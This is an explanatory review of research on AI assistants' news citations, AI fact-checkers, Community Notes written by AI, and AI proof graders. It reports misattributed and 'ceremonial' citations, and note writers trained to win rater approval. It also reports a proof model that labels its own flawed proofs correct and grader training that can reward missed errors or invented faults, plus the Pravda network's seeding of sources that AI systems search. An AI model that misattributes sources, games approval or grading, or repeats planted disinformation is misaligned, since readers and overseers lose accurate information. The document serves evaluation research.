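Gemini had by far the worst sourcing of the four assistants, and excluding it lowers the rate of significant sourcing problems from 31 to 18 per cent. It also had the fewest significant factual errors, though it did worse on quotes. The quality of an assistant's citations was therefore a poor guide to how often its answers were right.

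Part of Gemini's problem may come from how it was tested. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to CBC News" while linking to another source or to nothing. The journalists found wrong or unverifiable attributions of this kind in 54 per cent of Gemini's answers. People who don't make such a request might see fewer of them. But 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and an assistant that names a source it hasn't used is misleading regardless of the prompt.

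The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. But as precautions, each organisation's project team checked every significant issue for evidence, and the questions came from real searches rather than attempts to trick the assistants. "Sufficient context" is still a matter of judgement, and journalists may set a higher standard than most readers would.

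### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in its own results the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent in six months. However, the first test used paid versions of some assistants, while the second used only free ones. The questions also changed, and the second set probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

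The products have changed again since then. ChatGPT's free version ran GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by October 2025, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 2025 figures in July 2026. The figures are good evidence of how citations fail, but not of current assistants' error rates.

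The assistants now decline fewer questions, which may have made errors more likely. They refused to answer only 0.5 per cent of questions, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first test. The EBU and BBC cite a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In its tests, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they began searching the web, and they repeated more false claims. A search nearly always returns something, so an assistant now has material for answering questions it might once have declined.

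### Finding the article behind a quotation

Judging an answer about Yemen takes expertise, but some tasks have a single right answer, such as identifying the article an excerpt came from. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on this task in February 2025. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results the following month in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, gave each excerpt to every tool, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google would bring up the original article among the first three results.

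The AI tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 per cent, while Grok 3 was wrong 94 per cent of the time. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to an error page, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. An ordinary search engine is less likely to link to a missing page because it takes addresses from its index instead of generating them.

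The tools also gave little warning of their errors. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than the free versions from the same companies, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Copilot declined more often than it answered, which is inconvenient but lets readers know to look elsewhere.

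Few people ask an assistant to identify a quotation, so the 60 per cent figure does not estimate how often ordinary cited answers are wrong. The researchers also ran each query only once, and some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. A block can excuse a tool's failure to find the article, but not its naming a different one. All eight products are now old, and Grok 3 was in beta at the time.

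### Corrupting the pool of sources

An assistant can report its sources accurately and still repeat a lie that someone planted where its search would find it. In one example from the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a doubtful source when asked why Ukraine's President Zelensky doesn't wear suits. The source was a Czech website that, according to Czech Radio, the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.

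The best-known large-scale attempt to influence AI answers is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are aimed at search engines and AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, when asked about 15 false claims the network had spread, repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

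Writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disputed the size of the effect. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site. They attributed these cases mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else is available.

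The two results can be reconciled because NewsGuard tested how chatbots perform under pressure. It chose claims the network was known to have spread, and its method includes leading questions and prompts from people who want to produce disinformation, as well as innocent ones. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users meet the network's claims, which is probably much less than 33 per cent of the time. The problem is still harmful if data voids explain it, since someone who wants to spread a lie can choose an obscure subject or invent an event that no reputable outlet has reason to cover.

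False pages can also support one another. Suppose an AI-written site publishes an article with an invented statistic, a second site rewrites the article and cites the first, and a third cites the second. An assistant that links to all three seems to have three sources, but they all rely on the same invented number. Running two proof checkers that share a bug has the same weakness.

Honest pages can create a milder version of the problem. The Tow Center found AI tools citing copies of articles on Yahoo News and AOL, which provide no evidence beyond the originals. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A reader without a subscription could not find out who had first made the claim or why.

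### Programs that check support

Opening every link is slow, so developers also use AI models to check citations. The model splits an answer into separate claims and tests whether the passage cited for each claim entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of how people choose between AI answers that draw on web searches, sorts citations by whether they support the claim, contradict it or are irrelevant to it.

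Small differences in wording can make it hard to check whether a source supports a claim. One Gemini answer in the EBU and BBC study listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods subject to US tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. The claim and the page share nearly all their important words, so a checker that mostly matches words would accept the citation.

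*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested AI fact-checkers on a large collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. GPT-4 and a much smaller specialised model both scored about 75 per cent on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Newer models may well do better.

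Even a checker at that level is useful. Suppose an answer contains 100 cited claims, 80 of them supported, and the checker correctly judges 75 per cent of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It accepts 60 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones, so 92 per cent of the accepted claims have support, up from 80 per cent. But it also rejects 20 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones, so more than half its warnings are false alarms. That would be tolerable if an editor used the warnings to decide which links to open first, but less so if a program deleted every rejected claim.

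A support checker covers only the second of the four questions. It would probably accept Copilot's claim about the Oxford trial unless someone had set it to compare dates, and it would accept a claim copied faithfully from a Pravda site. Deciding whether a claim is true requires looking beyond the cited page, which systems that issue true-or-false verdicts are designed to do.

### How often people open the links

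Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* gives the best measurement of what people do, because it uses browsing records rather than self-reports. In March 2025, 900 US adults let the researchers track their browsing. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1 per cent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to these pages, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. Pew collected the summaries some weeks later and recorded at most three links from each, so it may have missed some clicks.

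People report clicking much more often than Pew observed. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 33 per cent of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. The survey covered several countries and counted people, while Pew counted visits, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. People probably remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

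Two figures from the institute's Digital News Report 2026 also appear to conflict because they are shares of different groups. Press Gazette reports that 42 per cent of people who use AI chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources, while The Decoder gives the figure as 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, including those who never use chatbots for news. Only about 10 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news, and 42 per cent of that is roughly 4 per cent.

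Not clicking is often reasonable, since nobody needs to verify every answer about a film's running time. But people who don't click haven't necessarily considered the risk and accepted it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 75 per cent of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Only 21 per cent said they used AI because its information was more reliable than other sources, while 64 per cent mentioned getting answers faster and more easily. Opening links reduces that advantage.

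### Citations that nobody checks

If people rarely open links, a bad citation may reassure them as much as a good one. Li and Aral tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) by showing 4,927 US adults answers taken from Google's AI summaries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented references had the same effect as valid ones.

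In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant links and others got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one. But people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, a different result from Li and Aral's. The random links were about unrelated subjects, so they were easier to recognise as wrong than invented links, which usually look right until someone opens them.

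Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, which took far less effort than opening the page, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10 per cent). When people had looked at random links, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of checked answers is small, but the result suggests that a bad citation no longer reassures people once they look at it.

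Better citations do little to raise an assistant's rating if developers judge it only by what users like. In *Search Arena*, people tended to prefer answers with more references. Training a model on those preferences would reward it for adding links, whether or not they supported its claims. Yle's journalists found many links that supported nothing in the answers they reviewed, and called them "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine sources for an answer it gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but it used only three. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

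## AI fact-checkers and the people who grade them

Researchers usually test an AI fact-checker, a program that judges whether claims are true, by comparing its verdicts with people's. Its measured accuracy therefore depends on how good those people's verdicts are.

### One claim at a time

Many fact-checkers resemble SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. As Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *DeepFact* (2026), SAFE splits an answer into single claims, searches Google several times for each, and judges whether the extracts Google returns support the claim. Given "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes", such a program should accept the claim about her birthplace and reject the one about her prizes.

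Researchers can turn these verdicts into a score called F1@K. The share of supported claims would be a poor score by itself, since an AI could get full marks by stating one safe fact. F1@K also rewards the number of supported claims, up to a target K that the researchers choose. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, its precision *P* is *S*/(*S* + *N*), its recall *R* is *S*/*K* (or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*), and

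F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Here are three answers to the same question, scored with two different targets:

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@20 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Short answer | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Long answer | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The short answer wins with a target of 8, but the long answer wins with a target of 20, even though 12 of its 30 claims lack support. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a target of 100 and, following SAFE, asks models for as many details and examples as possible, so an AI can raise its score by adding easy facts of little interest.

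The score also gives every claim the same weight. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. One answer falsely said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, then gave the number to call. Only a quarter of the claims, like the one about cost, directly answered the question. All six AI models tested as fact-checkers were worse at judging these claims than the surrounding details, so an average over all claims overstates how well the models check the part people asked about.

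### How often newer checkers are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested several fact-checkers on 621 claims from long research reports written by AI. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, matched the experts' final labels for 55.9 per cent of the claims and accepted only 41 per cent of those the experts considered supported. The evidence for such claims is often spread through a paper, and a search extract shows only a line or two. A general-purpose research agent accepted nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported.

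The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents and then goes back to them with detailed questions. It scored 83.4 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 per cent with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version costs about $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with hundreds of claims would cost hundreds of dollars.

A checker's acceptances can be much more reliable than its rejections. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people reviewed a sample of verdicts from VeriScore, a program similar to SAFE, using only the evidence that came with each verdict. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 per cent of the "supported" verdicts but only 65 per cent of the "unsupported" ones.

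Suppose VeriScore accepts 90 claims in an answer and rejects 10. At those rates, about 3 of the accepted claims and 6 or 7 of the rejected ones lack support, or roughly 9 in all. Its count of 10 errors is nearly right, although about a third of its warnings are false alarms. It may be good enough to compare two AI systems.

False alarms matter more as AI answers improve. OpenAI published error rates of 0.6 to 5.7 per cent for five models, including versions of GPT-5, on factual prompts with web browsing on. If 1 per cent of an AI's claims are false, and a checker catches all of them but also rejects 1 per cent of the true claims, about half of the checker's warnings are wrong.

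### Mistakes in the answer key

Huang and colleagues also tested the people who supplied the labels. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid some claims whose answers they already knew among the rest, mostly sentences they had altered to introduce an error. The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly. About four-fifths of these claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80 per cent. The specialists must have accepted many false claims that looked right.

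The researchers then showed the specialists the verdicts and arguments of three AI checkers, one after another, and let them revise their labels. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9 per cent. They did not simply defer to the AI. In 13.3 per cent of cases they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and in 2.8 per cent they gave up a right answer.

This result is encouraging for people working with AI, but it makes DeepFact-Eval's score harder to interpret. DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 was the last of the three checkers, and it later scored 87.2 per cent against labels it had helped to revise. The specialists decided each dispute, but if they and the AI made the same mistake, no dispute arose and the wrong label stayed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision could fit the labels to a checker's tendencies, and they plan to have experts re-audit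 the labels.

Older benchmarks have wrong labels too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7 per cent had the wrong label and another 9.1 per cent were ambiguous. One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a version of MiniCheck, the small specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

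To save work, Seo and colleagues had people inspect only 344 examples in which an AI model contradicted the label and gave reasons that three AI judges approved. The label was wrong in 117 of these, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68. An AI's disagreement with a human label can therefore be a good reason to recheck the label. But this search could not find a wrong label if all the models made the same mistake.

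### How far professional fact-checkers agree

The methods of professional fact-checkers are disputed, so they may not be a safer standard. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers give a single rating to statements containing several facts, and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They argued that these practices rest on an assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate. Splitting an answer into claims, as SAFE does, deals with the first objection. It doesn't help with "the tariffs caused the recession", which is already a single claim that economists might reasonably dispute.

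Amazeen (2015, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*) replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn on organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*) answered that shared political bias could explain such agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. This is a fair objection to treating agreement as evidence of accuracy, but a contradiction between two fact-checkers still shows that at least one of them is wrong.

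Professional fact-checkers often disagree about posts on the social network X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared human fact-checkers with Grok and Perplexity, which people on X can ask about a post. On a sample of 100 posts, the human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. Grok agreed with them 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures from the same project for 188 posts, on which the humans agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time and Grok matched a human almost as often, 57.9 per cent of the time.

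These figures don't mean that Grok is right 58 per cent of the time. Suppose every verdict is either "true" or "false", and two fact-checkers are each right 72 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60 per cent, of the time. An AI that never made a mistake would agree with each of them only 72 per cent of the time. Real ratings also include intermediate verdicts, which account for much of the disagreement. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts they both checked, but one rated the post "true" and the other "false" in only 13.6 per cent of cases.

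Matching the human verdict is harder when the rating scale has more steps. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Most did poorly, and web search helped only moderately. Giving the models summaries from PolitiFact more than tripled their average score. Good sources surely help, but these came from the same organisation whose ratings were used to grade the models. The test measures how well a model can work out PolitiFact's conclusion, and it would penalise a model for being right where PolitiFact was wrong.

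### Showing people an AI's verdicts

A fact-checker can also be accurate without helping the people who read its verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024). They showed 2,159 US adults 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see that verdict, and some saw a human fact-check.

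The table shows how ChatGPT judged the headlines and how belief in them differed between people who had to see its verdicts and people who saw none.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |
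| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

ChatGPT's verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the only clear effects on belief were harmful. One typical "unsure" reply began by saying that the event was possible, which readers may have taken as mild support. The increase in belief after "unsure" verdicts comes from only two headlines, so it may not hold for uncertain verdicts in general.

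ChatGPT's accuracy depends on how its unsure verdicts are counted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, counts them as wrong and reports 52 per cent. If they are excluded, ChatGPT was right in 21 of 25 cases, or 84 per cent. Four of its seven definite verdicts on true headlines were wrong, which neither figure shows.

The human fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 points, but they gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline and described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable. The researchers also collected this part of the data a year later. The comparison is good evidence that clear, correct verdicts help, but not that people learn more from a human fact-checker than from an equally accurate AI.

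In a newer experiment with better results, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 US participants, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. The experiment was not an exact replication, and its AI systems were much newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, so some people were judging the AI's brand as well as its evidence.

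### Notes that need approval from both sides

Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, relies on ratings from volunteers rather than labels from experts. The volunteers write short notes with sources and rate one another's notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, with only humans rating them, and X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

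A simple majority would favour whichever political side had more raters. X instead uses a statistical model, which De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) summarise in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and estimates the rating that a person *u* gives a note *n* as

*μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*.

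Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, and the rater intercept *i_u* is higher for people who rate generously. The factors *f_u* and *f_n* represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note intercept *i_n* is the approval that remains after accounting for these other terms. X shows notes whose intercept is high enough.

Suppose *μ* is 0.5, left-leaning raters have a factor of −1, right-leaning raters have a factor of 1, and nobody is unusually generous or strict. Nine left-leaning people rate a note 1, and one right-leaning person rates it 0. The average rating is 0.9, but a note factor of −0.5 and an intercept of 0 fit every rating, since they predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. A second note averages 0.9 within each group. A viewpoint factor can't account for this, because it would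 raise the prediction for one group and lower it for the other, so the model gives this note an intercept of 0.4.

The real model learns the factors from past ratings. These factors closely match political leanings, although nobody is asked about politics. The model also pulls a note's intercept towards 0 when the note has few ratings, so a few enthusiastic raters cannot get it shown.

### AI-written notes in 2025 and 2026

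The share of Community Notes written by AI grew quickly. An early count by the Tow Center, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. The news site Indicator put the AI share at about 18 per cent in early January 2026. By June, X's own AI writer alone produced 52 per cent of the notes shown, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system. On 42 per cent of the posts with a visible note, no human had proposed a note.

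Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI's notes higher ratings on average, but X showed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

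Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They praised the AI's sources more often than those in human notes, and criticised its notes for bias less often. But among the less favourable ratings, they called the AI's notes "incorrect" about as often as the human ones (24.0 per cent against 22.6 per cent). They were also more likely to say that the AI's note wasn't needed, often because it had corrected a joke. So the AI's advantage seems to have come from sourcing and tone, and there is no sign that raters found it more accurate.

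### Agreement and truth

People who usually disagree may still believe the same popular myth, in which case they may approve a note that repeats it and reject one that corrects it. However, Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 per cent of approved notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Those notes were written before AI writers joined, and on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

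AI makes the objection more serious because developers can train it to win approval. X's AI note writer uses a version of Grok trained on what raters previously found helpful. Another version predicts whether each note will succeed, and the system discards the likely failures. It can also delete a published note based on as few as three ratings. The writer searches for evidence, and one step compares images in a post with the sources. But the developers measure its success by ratings, so a persuasive mistake that raters miss counts as a success. A human who writes notes for approval has the same incentive, but cannot test and discard drafts on that scale.

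Human raters do catch some factual mistakes. De and colleagues studied a newer kind of note, which Grok drafts and then revises based on volunteers' suggestions. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim improved its rating the most. But few of these notes get enough ratings to be shown, so the shortage of human attention limits this check too.

The lack of a Community Note is weak evidence that a post on X is true. X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, whatever their ratings. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 per cent had a visible note. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the study, but X could not show any of them.

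### Asking Grok instead

Grok usually answers within seconds. Where it gave a clear verdict on these posts, it judged 51.4 per cent of them true, so it can reassure people about accurate posts, which Community Notes cannot do. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. This agreement does not measure accuracy, because the two systems may share errors. Readers often have little beyond the answer itself to judge it by, since only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

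Grok is least reliable on breaking news and manipulated images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) discusses its errors about an AI-generated video, viewed more than 6.8 million times, of a destroyed airport. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers' work.

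Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how participation would have developed without Grok and compared the projection with actual participation. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. AI writers can replace the missing notes, but under X's rules only people can rate notes.

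## AI models that grade proofs, and the models that grade the graders

X lets AI write Community Notes but leaves the rating to people. The Chinese company DeepSeek used AI for both writing and grading when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model wrote the proofs, another graded them, and a "meta-verifier" checked the grader's criticisms.

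Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This method also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and it doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, so DeepSeek needed a grader.

### A grader that could invent faults

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader practised on this sample. For each proof it wrote a review and gave a score *s*, and if the experts' score was *t*, its reward was

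1 − |*s* − *t*|,

provided that it kept to the required format.

This reward does not depend on the content of the review. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because it divides by a number that could be zero. A grader that also gives 0, but cites a nonexistent mistake three lines later, receives the full reward. Anyone who used its review to repair the proof would change the wrong line.

To remedy this, mathematicians scored a set of reviews on whether the faults they named were real and justified the grade, and DeepSeek trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. DeepSeek then retrained the grader, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's score. On proofs held back for testing, the meta-verifier's average score for the grader's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the grader had been trained to raise that score, so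 mathematicians scoring the same reviews might have found a smaller improvement.

The improved grader also learned to perform the meta-verifier's task, and its scores became the main reward for training the proof-writing model. When that model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore based about a quarter of the model's reward on how accurately it assessed its own proofs.

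### Where the human labels stop

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. At first, people labelled these proofs with the help of AI reviews. In the last two rounds of training, AI did all the labelling. The grader reviewed each proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on every review that reported a fault. If the vote upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

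The weak point is the rule for awarding a 1. The meta-verifier checks only the faults the grader names, and it is instructed to accept a review that finds none, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so it can catch false alarms but not missed errors. When experts supplied the scores, a grader that missed an error lost some of its reward. Once the system labels its own proofs, an error that every review misses produces a label of 1, and the next version of the grader is rewarded for missing it too.

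If an AI grader names a fault in a proof, a reader can check that fault directly, but if the grader finds none, the reader has to check the whole proof to confirm the result.

### How the proofs did in contests

Human experts graded DeepseekMath-V2's contest proofs, so those results don't depend on DeepSeek's own grader. The model reached gold-medal standard in two olympiads, solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. On a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, it scored 99.0 per cent on the basic problems and 61.9 per cent on the advanced ones, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

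In the contest runs, a single model wrote and graded the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, reviewed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 reviews or the model had completed 16 rounds. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed every review, and when the model failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. So on these 24 problems, its approval was a good guide to whether a proof was correct, even though it was judging its own work.

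Counting 64 reviews by one model as 64 separate opinions would be a mistake. If each review had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a fault, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model doesn't recognise that kind of fault at all, more reviews won't help.

### Errors that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are and whether AI judges favour models like themselves. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so by chance. If *o* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, the similarity is

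(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1 per cent, so *e* is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is about 0.4. (The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.)

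Nine models without an answer key then judged 39 models' written answers to questions from a difficult general benchmark. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This is partly because good judges resemble other good models, which deserve higher scores. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's answers.

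A judge's own mistakes could explain this without any favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The judge will also mark down models that know more than it does.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and it doesn't prove that similarity causes the generous marks. Newer studies have found that stronger models also share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well three leading AI judges from different companies could predict which of two answers people preferred. They were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation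 of 0.56. At that level, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, as in the fact-checking benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and listed disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

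Findings conflict on whether a judge from another company helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models too readily accepted wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and that strong reasoning models gained most from a checker from another family. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. A judge from a second family is worth trying, but its approval should not count as fully independent evidence.

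Models seem to have particular trouble catching their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written the answers. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it. With that difference in odds, a model that accepted 20 per cent of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37 and 68 per cent of its own.

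When AI models grade proofs, leniency towards everyone may be a larger problem than favouritism towards their own model family. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), seven AI judges and 48 human experts graded university-level proofs by five models. Favouritism changed the scores by a negligible −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge overall, passed 38 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75 per cent. These results don't show how often two judges missed the same fault.

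### Looking for one fault at a time

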